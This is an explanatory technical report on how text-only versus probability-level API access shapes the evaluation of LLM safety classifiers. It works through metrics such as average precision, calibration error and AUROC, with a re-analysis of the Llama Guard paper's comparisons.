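# Access to Model Output Probabilities in Safety Evaluation, and What Text-Only APIs Prevent

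## Background: token probabilities, API outputs and the metrics that use them

A large language model continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and one of them becomes the next token in the output. Companies usually sell access to these models through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send a prompt and receive a reply. Many of these APIs return only the text of the reply, without the probabilities.

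Most API customers don't miss token probabilities when they receive only text. Safety evaluators, who test whether a model gives dangerous help or whether a filter catches harmful requests, have more reason to want them, because much of what they measure consists of probabilities or rankings built from them. With text alone, some measurements are impossible, while others only require more queries or are less precise.

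### From logits to a chosen token

The model's last computation before output gives one raw number, the logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Logits can be of any size and either sign. The softmax function turns them into probabilities, which are positive and add up to 1. For token $i$ with logit $z_i$,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A model is asked whether a message is safe. For simplicity, its vocabulary has only three tokens: "unsafe" with logit 2, "safe" with logit 1 and "unclear" with logit 0. The exponentials of these logits are 7.389, 2.718 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.107, gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Real vocabularies have tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, but the arithmetic is the same. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding a constant to every logit would not change them.

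APIs that report token probabilities usually report them as log-probabilities, or logprobs. A logprob is the natural logarithm of a token's probability (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*), so it is 0 for a token with probability 1 and more negative for less likely tokens. The three tokens above have logprobs of −0.408, −1.408 and −2.408, which are exactly 1 apart, as their logits are.

A setting called temperature changes the probabilities before the choice. The software divides every logit by the temperature $T$ and then applies softmax:

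$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

| Token | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unsafe | 2 | 0.867 | 0.665 | 0.506 |
| safe | 1 | 0.117 | 0.245 | 0.307 |
| unclear | 0 | 0.016 | 0.090 | 0.186 |

Low temperatures concentrate probability on the most likely token and high temperatures spread it more evenly, but the ranking of the tokens stays the same. The formula is undefined at temperature 0, so by convention the software picks the token with the highest logit.

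Two other settings act at the same stage. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for its chat API, defines logit bias as a number between −100 and 100 that the API adds to a chosen token's logit before sampling. In the example, a bias of 1 on "safe" would make it as probable as "unsafe", at 0.468 each, and a bias of −100 would effectively ban it. The page also documents top-p, which limits sampling to the most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a set threshold. With top-p at 0.9, "unclear" could never appear, because the other two tokens have a combined probability of 0.910.

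The software then draws one token at random, in proportion to the probabilities that remain, and appends it to the text. The model computes new logits for the next position, and the process repeats until the reply ends. Unless the API returns the probabilities, the customer can't see them, so a verdict of "unsafe" looks the same whether the model gave it a probability of 0.51 or 0.99.

An evaluator can recover some of this information by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that sampling adds randomness to a measurement, whereas a model's logprobs stay fixed apart from small numerical differences. With 100 runs at temperature 1, an estimate of the 0.665 above has a standard error of about 0.047, and reducing that to 0.01 takes roughly 2,200 runs. OpenAI returns up to 128 replies to a single request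 and bills for the tokens in all of them. With top-p at 0.9, however, "unclear" would never appear, no matter how many runs the evaluator did.

### Five levels of access

There are several levels of access between seeing only a model's text replies and having the model itself, and what evaluators need is often available at one level but not at the one below it.

| Level | What the evaluator receives | What the evaluator can work out |
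|---|---|---|
| 1. Text only | The generated text | Verdicts, and their frequency over repeated runs |
| 2. Logprobs of generated tokens | The text, the logprob of each token in it, and those of a few alternatives | A graded score for a short verdict, if the relevant words are on the list |
| 3. Scoring of supplied text | The logprob of each token in a text that the evaluator wrote | The probability of any given answer, including one the model would almost never produce |
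| 4. Full logit vector | A number for every token in the vocabulary | The whole distribution over the next token |
| 5. White-box access | Weights, activations and gradients, with the ability to fine-tune | All of the above, and the model's internal workings |

When commercial APIs offer anything beyond text, they offer the second level. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports logprobs from 164 of 710 working endpoints (23%) on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. Depending on the provider, these endpoints return 5, 8 or 20 values per token. In Dong's example, a Gemini model classifies the sentence "I am not sure if I really like this restaurant a lot." as "Neutral" with a logprob of −0.0214. The alternatives "Positive" and "Negative" have logprobs of −4.8219 and −5.6293. The three logprobs correspond to probabilities of 0.979, 0.008 and 0.004, and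 the remaining probability, just under 0.01, belongs to tokens not on the list.

A measurement can fail when a token it needs is missing from the returned list. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) tested whether parts of the context that should not count still affect an AI agent's choice of action. The researchers asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini whether the context supported a proposed action, once with the invalid parts present and once without, and computed log P(yes) − log P(no) from the first token of each answer. Under one of three prompt wordings, they had to exclude five GPT-4o-mini cases because "yes" or "no" was not among the top tokens returned. They used this yes/no test as a fallback because their main method needed the probability of a target text that they supplied themselves (the third level), which some closed APIs do not provide even though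 they return logprobs for generated tokens. They describe the yes/no test as weaker than the main audit and not equivalent to it.

To score a supplied text $y$ after a prompt $x$, the software feeds the model the text one token at a time and adds up the logprobs of the tokens that actually come next, whether or not the model would have chosen them:

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{j} \log p(y_j \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{j-1})$$

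Practitioners call this teacher forcing. It is the usual way to run multiple-choice tests on models with public weights. The evaluator scores each answer option by its log-probability, often divided by the number of tokens so that short options gain no advantage, and counts the highest-scoring option as the model's answer. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) devotes an appendix to such procedures because many of them circulated as folk knowledge.

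Without this third level, evaluators end up testing different models in different ways. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a benchmark of higher mathematics, ranks the answer options by log-likelihood for open-weight models but uses generated text for closed ones, because their probabilities were not available. *Lessons from the Trenches* cites evidence that these two methods give different results on multiple-choice benchmarks. The format of the question can also have a large effect. On the commonsense test HellaSwag, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reports 79.1% accuracy for the model OPT (175B) when each option has its own prompt and 30.2%, close to chance, when all the options appear together. The second setup also included five worked examples and the first none, so format was not the only difference. A gap between an open and a closed model on such a benchmark may therefore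 come partly from the scoring method.

The fourth level differs from the second in having no cut-off, so it covers every token. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so a complete list of logprobs carries the same information as the logits, up to that constant. Some measures need the probability of every token. One is the entropy of the distribution, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, a common measure of how uncertain the model is. The entropy is 0.832 in the three-token example, but an evaluator with only the top few values can only bound it.

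*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines the fifth level, white-box access, as full access to the system, including weights, activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune. The levels are cumulative. As *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out, anyone who holds the weights can compute the logprobs, so access to weights is strictly stronger than access to logprobs. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) also uses a cumulative scale, but it treats logits and logprobs as a single step above plain output and then counts each hidden layer as a further step. That is reasonable for a study of what internals add, but it merges the second, third and fourth levels above, and the cases just described fell between those levels.

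Authors disagree about whether "black-box" includes logprobs, so the usual terms are of little help here. Casper and colleagues class sampling probabilities as "grey-box" access, an intermediate category, and Cen and Alur class logprobs the same way. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists log-probabilities and logits as two separate grey-box methods. By contrast, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* describes a language model as a "black box" that returns the log-probabilities of both prompt and completion, which is the third level. *Data Contamination Calibration for Black-box LLMs* (2024) applies the term to GPT-4 behind an API that gave the top few probabilities but not those of every token in a supplied text. In research on uncertainty, *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection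 in Large Language Models* (2025) classes token probabilities as grey-box, while *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) classes them as white-box.

A claim that black-box testing is or is not enough can therefore mean three different things. To avoid this ambiguity, this report uses "text-only access" for the first level, "probability access" for the second to the fourth, and "white-box access" for only the fifth. Below, "black-box API" means text-only access unless otherwise noted.

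### Scores, labels and thresholds

Many safety tests involve a classifier, such as a guard model that reads a prompt or response and labels it safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard is one example. An evaluator with access to the probabilities of the verdict tokens can also compute a graded score, for instance by dividing the probability of "unsafe" by the combined probability of "unsafe" and "safe". In the three-token example, the score is 0.665 / 0.910 = 0.731. The operator can convert scores back into labels by setting a threshold and flagging every item that scores at or above it.

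Flagging goes wrong in two ways, and two measures keep track of them. Let TP (true positives) be the number of harmful items flagged, FP (false positives) the number of safe items flagged, and FN (false negatives) the number of harmful items missed. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

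Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags. F1 is their harmonic mean, so it is low if either one is low.

Suppose a classifier scores ten messages, four harmful (H) and six safe (S). The last two columns give precision and recall when the threshold equals each row's score, which flags that row's message and every message above it.

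| Score | Truth | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | H | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.91 | H | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.84 | S | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.72 | H | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.65 | S | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 0.40 | H | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 0.22 | S | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| 0.10 | S | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | S | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | S | 0.40 | 1.00 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags five messages, three of them harmful. Precision is 0.60, recall 0.75 and F1 0.667. An evaluator who receives only labels can measure performance only at that threshold. With the scores, the evaluator can see that 0.5 is a poor choice. Raising the threshold to 0.7 removes a false alarm without missing any more harmful messages. Lowering it to 0.4 catches the last harmful message without adding a false alarm, and F1 rises to 0.80. Which of these is better depends on how serious a missed message is compared with a false alarm,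 and that presumably differs between a hospital chatbot and a video-game forum.

Average precision (AP) summarises the whole table in one number. It weights the precision at each threshold by the recall gained there:

$$AP = \sum_k (R_k - R_{k-1})\,P_k$$

where $P_k$ and $R_k$ are precision and recall after the top $k$ items, and $R_0 = 0$. Recall rises only when the next item down is harmful, so without ties AP is the mean of the precision values at the harmful items:

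$$AP = \frac{1 + 1 + \tfrac{3}{4} + \tfrac{4}{6}}{4} = 0.854$$

A perfect ordering, with all four harmful messages on top, would give an average precision (AP) of 1. In a large test set, a random ordering gives an AP roughly equal to the share of harmful items, so AP measured on a set that is half harmful is a poor estimate of AP on live traffic where one message in a thousand is harmful. Many papers use AP interchangeably with the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), although methods of drawing the curve between points differ slightly.

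Labels alone are not enough for this calculation. Someone could still force it by treating the labels as scores of 1 and 0, which leaves five messages tied at the top and five at the bottom. If tied messages enter together, the formula gives 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.55. The classifier's result falls from 0.854 to 0.55 only because its output was rounded, so comparing it with a rival that supplied full scores would be badly unfair.

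### Calibration

Dong recommends accepting a classification only when its probability passes a level such as 90%, and describes logprobs as "a direct measure of the model's confidence". Confidence can be misplaced, though. A classifier is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that among all the messages it scores at 0.9, nine in ten are in fact harmful:

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{score} = q) = q \quad \text{for every } q$$

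Few items share exactly the same score, so evaluators sort them into bins. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency, with each bin weighted by its size:

$$ECE = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\,\bar{y}_b - \bar{s}_b\,\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of items in bin $b$, $n$ is the total number of items, $\bar{s}_b$ is the mean score in the bin, and $\bar{y}_b$ is the share of its items that are harmful. With two bins split at 0.5, the upper five messages have a mean score of 0.82 and a harmful share of 0.60, and the lower five have a mean score of 0.156 and a harmful share of 0.20. The gaps are 0.22 and 0.044, so ECE is 0.132. With five bins of equal width, the same ten scores give an ECE of 0.208.

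That jump comes partly from the tiny sample, but ECE depends on the binning in larger samples too, so an ECE value reported without its bins is hard to interpret. Conventions also differ on which probability is binned. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning, uses 15 bins and the probability of whichever label the model chose, rather than the probability of one fixed class such as "harmful".

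The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between each score $s_i$ and the truth $y_i$, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for safe:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (s_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and the ten messages give 0.164. The two safe messages at 0.84 and 0.65 account for well over half of that. The score improves with both better separation of harmful from safe messages and better calibration, so it does not measure either one alone.

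AP depends only on the order of the scores, while calibration depends on their values. Suppose the ten scores came from a choice between two tokens, and the operator halves the temperature. Every score moves towards 0 or 1. For example, 0.84 becomes 0.965, 0.65 becomes 0.775 and 0.40 becomes 0.308. The order of the messages stays the same, so AP is still 0.854. No score crosses 0.5, so the labels, precision and recall at that threshold don't change. But ECE rises from 0.208 to 0.238 in five bins and from 0.132 to 0.220 in two, and the Brier score rises from 0.164 to 0.203. Someone with only one set of labels from each version could not tell the two versions apart.

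The reverse case is a classifier that gives every message a score of 0.40. Four in ten messages in this set are harmful, so its ECE is zero. Its AP is 0.40, because identical scores cannot rank harmful messages above harmless ones.

A score used for ranking may not be a probability. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (2025) discusses one such score, the average negative log-probability of a response, which is a simple measure of the model's uncertainty while generating it. The score has no upper bound, and the paper rates it as more useful for ranking than as a standalone value. An evaluator could compute an AP from it directly, but would need known outcomes to map it onto a scale from 0 to 1 before checking its calibration.

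## Llama Guard: comparing safety classifiers with and without scores

Meta released Llama Guard, a guard model with public weights, in December 2023. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) compared it with four other tools. Two of them, OpenAI's moderation API and the Perspective API from Google's Jigsaw unit, returned scores. The other two, Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety API and OpenAI's GPT-4, gave no probabilities. The researchers called it "infeasible" to compute average precision for these two, left them out of the main results, and compared them in an appendix by precision, recall and F1. Few papers describe this problem so openly, and this one reports enough numbers to determine what the appendix leaves unknown.

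### A score from one token

Llama Guard is a fine-tuned version of Meta's smallest Llama 2 model, which has 7 billion parameters. Its input contains a list of unsafe categories with descriptions, a conversation, and an instruction to assess either the user's messages or the assistant's. The first line of its output is "safe" or "unsafe". If the verdict is "unsafe", a second line lists the violated categories. Each of the two words is a single token, so the first token gives the verdict and its probability gives the score. To score one category, such as self-harm, an evaluator puts only that category in the input and again needs only the first token's probability.

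The team built its training and test data from the first user message of each conversation in Anthropic's published harmlessness data set. An internal Llama model wrote a reply to each message, sometimes cooperating and sometimes refusing, and Meta's in-house red team labelled both the message and the reply. This produced 13,997 prompt-response pairs. The team used a random three quarters for fine-tuning and the rest, about 3,500 pairs, for testing. Of the prompts, 6,769 (48.4%) were unsafe, and more than half of those fell under criminal planning.

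The Llama Guard paper reports its main results as area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). OpenAI's moderation API and Perspective return a separate score for each category, and the paper uses the highest as the overall score.

| Tool | Meta's prompts | Meta's responses | OpenAI's moderation set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.945 | 0.953 | 0.847 | 0.626 |
| OpenAI moderation API | 0.764 | 0.769 | 0.856 | 0.588 |
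| Perspective API | 0.728 | 0.699 | 0.787 | 0.532 |

Much of the wide gap on Meta's own data arises because Llama Guard was trained on three quarters of that data set, with the same list of categories, while the other tools follow different policies. OpenAI's eleven categories, for example, include nothing on weapons or drugs. On prompts about guns and illegal weapons, OpenAI's tool had an AUPRC of 0.035, barely above the roughly 0.022 that a random ordering would give. That score is low mostly because OpenAI did not build the tool to catch such prompts.

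On OpenAI's set of 1,680 prompts, OpenAI's tool initially scored slightly higher than Llama Guard. Llama Guard overtook it when the researchers added two to four examples per category to its input, which raised its AUPRC to 0.872. ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots, is the fairest of the four tests because none of the tools had trained on it. Llama Guard had the highest AUPRC on that test, by 0.038.

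### Two tools without scores

In the appendix, Inan and colleagues set every threshold to 0.5 and reported the resulting labels. GPT-4 had no threshold because it answered a prompt asking for a classification. The table below gives their results on Meta's prompts. The last two columns were calculated for this report from their figures, as explained below.

| Tool | AUPRC | Precision | Recall | F1 | False-positive rate (derived) | Precision at 1% harmful (derived) |
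|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.945 | 0.880 | 0.864 | 0.872 | 11% | 7.3% |
| GPT-4 | none | 0.717 | 0.947 | 0.816 | 35% | 2.7% |
| Azure | none | 0.788 | 0.515 | 0.623 | 13% | 3.9% |
| OpenAI moderation API | 0.764 | 0.874 | 0.250 | 0.389 | 3.4% | 7.0% |
| Perspective API | 0.728 | 0.817 | 0.219 | 0.346 | 4.6% | 4.6% |

Llama Guard has the higher F1, but GPT-4 caught more of the unsafe prompts. Each row is one point on a precision-recall curve, and the paper doesn't print the curves. An evaluator with Llama Guard's scores could compare the two models fairly by lowering its threshold until its recall matched GPT-4's 0.947, then checking whether its precision was still above GPT-4's 0.717. Llama Guard's AUPRC of 0.945 isn't enough to tell, because recall above 0.947 accounts for only about a twentieth of the area. The opposite adjustment, making GPT-4 stricter until its recall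 fell to Llama Guard's 0.864, was not possible because GPT-4 gave only labels.

The appendix is more useful for responses, where Llama Guard had higher precision than GPT-4 (0.900 against 0.813) and higher recall (0.867 against 0.788). GPT-4 might still do better at some other threshold.

The results for OpenAI's moderation API and Azure show that a comparison at a single threshold can mislead. Azure's F1 is far higher, at 0.623 against 0.389, yet a filter that flagged every prompt would have an F1 of 0.652 on this data set (recall 1, precision 0.484), higher than Azure, OpenAI's moderation API or Perspective. OpenAI's tool has a low F1 mainly because 0.5 is a poor threshold for it. At that threshold, it caught a quarter of the unsafe prompts. The area under its precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is 0.764, and the part up to a recall of 0.25 can contribute at most 0.25, so precision must average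 at least 0.69 over the rest of the curve. A lower threshold would therefore have caught far more unsafe prompts at a tolerable precision. Without the AUPRC, a reader of the appendix would probably conclude that the tool was nearly useless on this data.

### What happens when harm is rare

Nearly half of Meta's prompts were unsafe, which is far more than most products see. To estimate how the tools would do on ordinary traffic, we need the false-positive rate (FPR), the share of safe items that a classifier wrongly flags. Inan and colleagues don't report it, but it follows from precision, recall and the share of unsafe items $\pi$:

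$$\text{FPR} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \text{recall} \times \frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}$$

The paper gives $\pi$ only for the whole data set (48.4%), not for the test portion. A random split should leave the share about the same, so $\pi/(1-\pi)$ is roughly 0.937. The formula implies that GPT-4 wrongly flagged about 35% of the safe prompts (0.937 × 0.947 × 0.395 = 0.35) and Llama Guard about 11% (0.937 × 0.864 × 0.136 = 0.11).

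Now suppose that 1% of messages are harmful, and that recall and FPR stay the same. Precision at the new share $\pi'$ is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi' \times \text{recall}}{\pi' \times \text{recall} + (1-\pi') \times \text{FPR}}$$

Of 100,000 messages, 1,000 would be harmful. GPT-4 would catch 947 of them and raise about 34,700 false alarms, for a precision of 2.7%. Llama Guard would catch 864 and raise about 10,900 false alarms, for a precision of 7.3%. On Meta's test set, the two precisions were much higher and proportionally closer, at 71.7% for GPT-4 and 88.0% for Llama Guard. On this traffic, GPT-4 would catch 83 more harmful messages than Llama Guard but give reviewers about three times as many false alarms to read.

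Both error rates are probably higher than they would be in everyday use, because the safe prompts came from a data set about harmlessness and are likely to be closer to the borderline than requests for recipes or help with spreadsheets. But the paper's results by category still show the effect of rarity. For outside tools, the researchers compared each category's prompts with safe prompts only. Self-harm prompts make up about 1.2% of such a mixture, and GPT-4 caught all of them with a precision of 0.039. The formula predicts 0.034 with an FPR of 35%. Llama Guard's precision on self-harm was 0.821, but that figure isn't comparable because its input listed only self-harm as unsafe, whereas GPT-4's figure appears to reflect a general verdict.

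An operator who finds 10,900 false alarms unacceptable can raise Llama Guard's threshold. The FPR would have to fall from 11% to about 0.9% for half of all alarms to be genuine, assuming recall stayed at 0.864. But raising the threshold would also lower recall, and the operator could use the scores on a labelled test set to measure by how much before any user was affected.

When GPT-4 returns only a verdict, the operator has no score threshold to adjust. The operator can reword the prompt, for instance by asking the model to flag only clear violations, but can't know in advance how this will change the balance between missed violations and false alarms. Rewording may also change the order in which the model would rank messages, which moving a threshold never does. Each wording needs its own test run, which gives one more operating point.

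### Was average precision really infeasible?

The paper's claim is too strong for Azure. The Azure API graded each text from 0 to 6 in four categories, with 6 the most severe. These grades are not probabilities, but average precision needs only an ordering, which they provide. Inan and colleagues took the highest grade across categories, tried each threshold from 1 to 6, and kept the one with "the highest average precision for the dataset", so they had enough data for a curve with six points.

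Such a curve is coarse because many texts share the same grade. Rounding the ten scores in the background example to a scale from 0 to 6 lowers their average precision from 0.854 to 0.733, compared with 0.55 for labels alone. Part of any gap between Azure and Llama Guard would come from this rounding, so a fair comparison would round Llama Guard's scores in the same way. The result is still worth reporting with this limitation noted.

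The overall scores the paper uses for OpenAI and Perspective are the highest category scores, so they aren't strictly probabilities of harm either. If a text had a 50% chance of being hateful and, independently, a 50% chance of being violent, the probability of at least one violation would be 75%, but its overall score would be 50%. This would matter for calibration, but not for AUPRC as long as the scores still rank the texts sensibly.

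GPT-4 is a harder case because a single "safe" or "unsafe" verdict can't rank the items within each group. The researchers could have asked GPT-4 to write a severity grade like Azure's, though nobody knows how well those grades would have ordered the prompts. They could also have asked for the verdict many times and counted the answers. A hundred runs for each test prompt would have meant about 350,000 verdicts, and the counts would still have been least informative where an operator with rare harm needs them most. For example, a prompt to which GPT-4 gives a 99.9% probability of "unsafe" and one at 99.999% will usually both come out as 100 out of 100, whereas the logprobs would separate them.

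OpenAI removed the obstacle for GPT-4 within days of Meta's paper, which is dated 13 December 2023. In *New models and developer products announced at DevDay*, OpenAI had already promised log-probabilities for GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo "in the next few weeks". It added support for them in chat completions on 17 December, according to the *Changelog* (2023) for its TypeScript library. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a guide dated 20 December, uses GPT-4 as the default model in its code and recommends log-probabilities for setting classification thresholds. The API returned up to five alternatives for each token, which should be enough for a choice between two words.

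An evaluator could also use the logprobs of alternative tokens to break some ties between easy items. In one of the guide's examples, a model sorts a headline under "Technology" with a logprob that rounds to 0.0, a value many easy items would share. The runner-up token has a logprob of −18.75, compared with −16.0 for the runner-up on another easy headline.

Customers who used GPT-4 through Microsoft's cloud had to wait longer for logprobs, so what an evaluator could measure with the same model depended on who hosted it. In *Does gpt-4-1106-preview support logprobs?*, a thread on Microsoft's support site, a company representative replied on 12 June 2024 that the parameter was not available for GPT-4 there. Microsoft's *What's new in Azure OpenAI Service* lists logprobs as an addition in API version 2024-06-01, but another user in the thread still reported having no access that October.

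OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, does not support logprobs. Anyone repeating Meta's comparison with OpenAI's newer models may therefore lack output probabilities, as Inan and colleagues initially did.

### AUPRC or AUROC

Researchers also disagree about whether AUPRC is the right summary when scores are available. The main alternative is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It does not depend on how common harmful items are, because neither recall nor the false-positive rate does.

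Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) argue in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that the ROC curve's independence from class balance is a problem. They simulated a classifier that, at one threshold, finds 500 of 1,000 positives and wrongly flags 16% of the negatives. With 1,000 negatives, it raises 160 false alarms, and about 75% of the flagged items are truly positive. With 10,000 negatives, it raises 1,600 false alarms, and only about 25% are truly positive. The point on the ROC curve is the same in both cases, so a reader can easily overlook how many of the flagged items are false alarms in the second.

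They also re-tested several programs that search genomes for genes of a certain kind, using real data with 111 positives and 13,444 negatives. RNAmicro had the best AUROC, 0.886, but an AUPRC of only 0.054. MiRFinder had the best AUPRC, 0.106, but an AUROC of 0.772, so the choice of metric determined which program ranked first. The original MiRFinder study had the same problem as Meta's appendix, because it drew a full curve for its own program but gave only single points for seven competitors.

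McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the common belief that AUPRC is the better metric whenever positives are rare. They show that the two areas can be written in nearly the same form:

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_t\left[\text{FPR}(t)\right]$$

$$\text{AUPRC} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_t\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{P(\text{score} > t)}\right]$$

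In both formulas, $t$ is the score of a randomly chosen positive item and $\mathbb{E}_t$ is the average over such items. AUPRC divides each false-positive rate by the share of all items that score above $t$. That share is small near the top of the ranking, so false positives there lower AUPRC much more than false positives further down.

The ten-message example has two places where a safe message is ranked directly above a harmful one. Swapping either pair raises AUROC from 0.875 to 0.917. Swapping the higher pair raises average precision from 0.854 to 0.917, but swapping the lower one raises it only to 0.888. McDermott and colleagues prove that, in general, every such correction raises AUROC by the same amount, while AUPRC rises more for corrections near the top.

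The choice between AUROC and AUPRC therefore depends more on the consequences of each kind of error than on how rare harmful content is. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUPRC when false alarms are the more serious error, as when a drug company can afford to test only its most promising molecules. They recommend AUROC when misses are more serious, as in early cancer screening, because the cases a classifier misses are the ones it gives low scores. They also prefer AUROC when nobody has yet decided how the classifier will be used. By that reasoning, the case for AUROC is stronger for a filter meant to stop requests for help with biological weapons than for one that hides rude comments.

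Another objection to AUPRC is that it can be unfair. Under certain assumptions, including perfect calibration in the group where positives are rarer, it provably rewards improvements in the group where positives are common. In a simulation with two groups, one with 5% positives and the other with 1%, selecting models by AUPRC helped the 5% group and, in one set-up, made results worse for the 1% group. The effect on real data was milder. The experiments included no guard models, but a multilingual filter could have the same problem if harmful messages were much more frequent in one language than in another.

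The belief they criticise is widespread. They found 424 papers that make the claim, 167 of them without a citation. Of the 257 that do cite a source, 135 cite only sources that don't make the claim.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Saito and Rehmsmeier mainly discuss what a person can learn from a plot of a finished classifier's performance, and their example of the 1,600 false alarms is still valid. McDermott and colleagues accept that the curves are useful for showing how a classifier would perform in use, but they object to choosing between models by a single area under the curve. Inan and colleagues blur this distinction when they justify AUPRC as useful for selecting a threshold, which requires the curve itself. Class imbalance can't have been much of a reason to use AUPRC on Meta's own data either, since nearly half the prompts were unsafe.

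For a filter with a known purpose, recall at a fixed false-positive rate, say 1%, is arguably more useful than either area, because both areas include thresholds that no operator would choose. But measuring recall at a fixed rate also requires scores, so switching to it doesn't help an evaluator who has only labels.

### Guard-model comparisons in 2026

Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) still read the score from the first token in *TWGuard*. The researchers, at the Taiwanese telecoms company Chunghwa Telecom, fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 on prompts from Taiwan, where general guard models often fail on local slang and a mixture of Mandarin and Taiwanese Hokkien. If the first token is "unsafe", the score is that token's probability, and if it is "safe", the score is 1 minus its probability. They need only the logprob of the generated token, which is the minimum that any API with probability access provides.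 When the first token is "safe", the rule also counts the probability of every other token as "unsafe", but tokens other than those two should have a tiny share in a model trained to answer with one of two words.

On 665 test prompts, 20% of them unsafe, fine-tuning raised AUPRC from 0.654 to 0.970 and recall from 0.564 to 0.940. Unlike recall alone, AUPRC can show whether the original model needed retraining or only a lower threshold, as OpenAI's moderation API did in Meta's test. The original model's precision was 0.843 at a recall of 0.564. If precision averaged at least that much up to that recall, an AUPRC of 0.654 means that it averaged no more than 0.41 at higher recall. Lowering the threshold would have added mostly false alarms, so the model needed retraining.

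The fine-tuned model's false-positive rate of 0.2% is uncertain because it is based on a single false alarm among 532 safe test prompts. If 1% of traffic were harmful, that rate would imply a precision of about 83%, but one more false alarm in the test would have reduced the precision to 72%. Reducing this uncertainty requires more safe test prompts, even when scores are available.

Chu and colleagues compared TWGuard with four other guard models only by F1 and false-positive rate. All four have public weights, so lack of access didn't prevent a comparison using scores. Qwen3Guard was the only model they tested at two settings, since it has a middle label, "controversial", between safe and unsafe. Counting "controversial" as unsafe improved its F1 but tripled its false-positive rate, to 3.9%. A third label thus gives an operator two possible settings, just as Azure's seven grades gave six.

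*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a broader comparison by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, uses only labels. It covers specialist guard models, OpenAI's moderation API and two general models on 7,232 prompts. Artificial Analysis ran it in partnership with NVIDIA, whose own guard models were among those tested, and describes the analysis as independent. The company converted every output to "safe" or "unsafe" and ranked the models by F1, averaged over three data sets with equal weight. Using labels is practical because the models answer in very different formats, and some reason at length before giving a verdict, which complicates the use of token probabilities.

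But F1 depends on how common harm is, and the three data sets differ widely. About 7% of the prompts in ToxicChat are toxic, while 44% of those in XSTest, a set designed to provoke false alarms, are unsafe. A classifier with a recall of 0.85 and a false-positive rate of 10% on both would have an F1 of 0.86 on XSTest and 0.53 on ToxicChat. An average of such scores is hard to interpret for a product with its own rate of harm. The difference in how common harm is probably also explains part of Llama Guard's drop from 0.945 on Meta's prompts to 0.626 on ToxicChat, since a random ordering would score about 0.48 on Meta's prompts and 0.07 on ToxicChat.

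Artificial Analysis reports recall and specificity (1 minus the false-positive rate) separately, and neither depends on how common harmful content is. It advises buyers to choose a restrictive model for high-stakes uses and a permissive one for casual chat. That advice is sensible for models that supply only labels, but when scores are available, a filter's restrictiveness depends largely on its threshold, which can be changed in one line of code. A buyer who rejects a permissive model for a medical product may be rejecting the best classifier on the list because of its threshold setting.

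## Detecting harmful requests from the first token's logits

Using a guard model means training and running a second model beside the first. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (Hu, Piet and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes detecting harmful requests with the model that is already answering the user. Its method, MULI (Moderation Using LLM Introspection), computes a harmfulness score from the logits for the first token of the reply, so it can block a request before the user sees any text.

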